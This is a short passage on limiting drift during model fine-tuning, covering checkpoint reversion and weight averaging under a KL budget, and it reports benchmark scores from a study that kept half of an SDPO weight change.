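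If a round exceeds the budget, the developer can return to the previous checkpoint or average the new weights with the old ones. Halving a small weight change cuts the KL to about a quarter. Wang and colleagues kept half of the weight change, and only its strongest directions, in a model trained with SDPO on mathematics. Its score on a logic test recovered from 74.5% to 79.4%, close to the original 81.6%. Its accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 56.4% to 50.2%, still far above the 32.7% it started with.
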